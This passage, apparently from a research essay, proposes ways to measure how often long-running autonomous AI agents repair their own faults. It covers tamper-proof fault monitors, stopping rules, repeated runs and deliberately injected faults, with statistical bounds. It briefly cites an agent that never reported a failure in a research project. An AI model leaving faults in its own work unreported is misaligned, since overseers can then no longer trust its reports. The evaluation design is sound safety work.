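The direct way to measure $f$ is to withhold help for a fixed period, log every fault, and record which ones the agent repairs. *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, a blog post, describes something close to an informal version of this, in which an agent ran for 23 days without human contact. The agent fell into a loop of repetitive posting, noticed the loop, and recovered. But its actions had no consequences outside its container (an isolated software environment), so little could go badly wrong.

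Even taken at face value, 23 days is weak evidence. With no fatal problem in 552 hours, the 95% upper bound on $rf$ is 3/552 per hour, and at that rate the chance of lasting 30 days is only 2%. The true chance may be far higher, but one run provides too little data to establish that.

A better experiment would work as follows:

1. **Fix the system.** The operator chooses the model, scaffold, instructions and budget, then leaves them alone for at least as long as the period it wants to make claims about. Zhao's results suggest that shorter tests could be misleading.
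2. **Define the outcomes in advance.** These include what counts as a fault, when the agent has stopped, and when it has failed at its task while still running.
3. **Log faults independently.** A monitor that the agent can't edit records each fault, when it began, and whether the agent noticed, diagnosed and repaired it. In an article from O'Reilly, a developer describes a failure in an automated research project that the agent never reported. The developer found it only after the results stopped improving.
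4. **Set rules for stopping.** Staff step in if the agent is about to harm someone, break the law or exceed its budget. Since these may be the worst faults, the operator should calculate $f$ twice, first assuming that all of them would have been fatal and then that none would.
5. **Repeat the run.** Several copies start from the same state, and the operator replaces any that stop.

Suppose ten agents run for 30 days, or 7,200 agent-hours in total, and have one fault per 100 hours, which makes 72 faults. If seven are fatal, $f$ is about 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 19%. At the same fault rate, an agent's chance of lasting 30 days without help would be between 25% and 70%. This range is still wide, but much narrower than the 0.07% to 93% in the first example.

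Some important faults are too rare to wait for, so the operator could also cause them by stopping the agent's server, filling its disk, letting a password expire or adding a false statement to the agent's notes. If agents repaired 30 out of 30 faults of one kind, the 95% upper bound on $f$ for that kind would be about 10%. The operator would need to report these results separately, because planned faults may be easier to repair than natural ones.

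A business with real customers can't safely ignore its agent for a month, but when a fault poses no danger, it could have software choose at random whether staff respond immediately or wait a day. The delayed cases would show how often the agent recovers within that day, and comparing the two groups would show how much the help achieved. The AI Village could do this fairly easily, since its staff already leave many problems alone.
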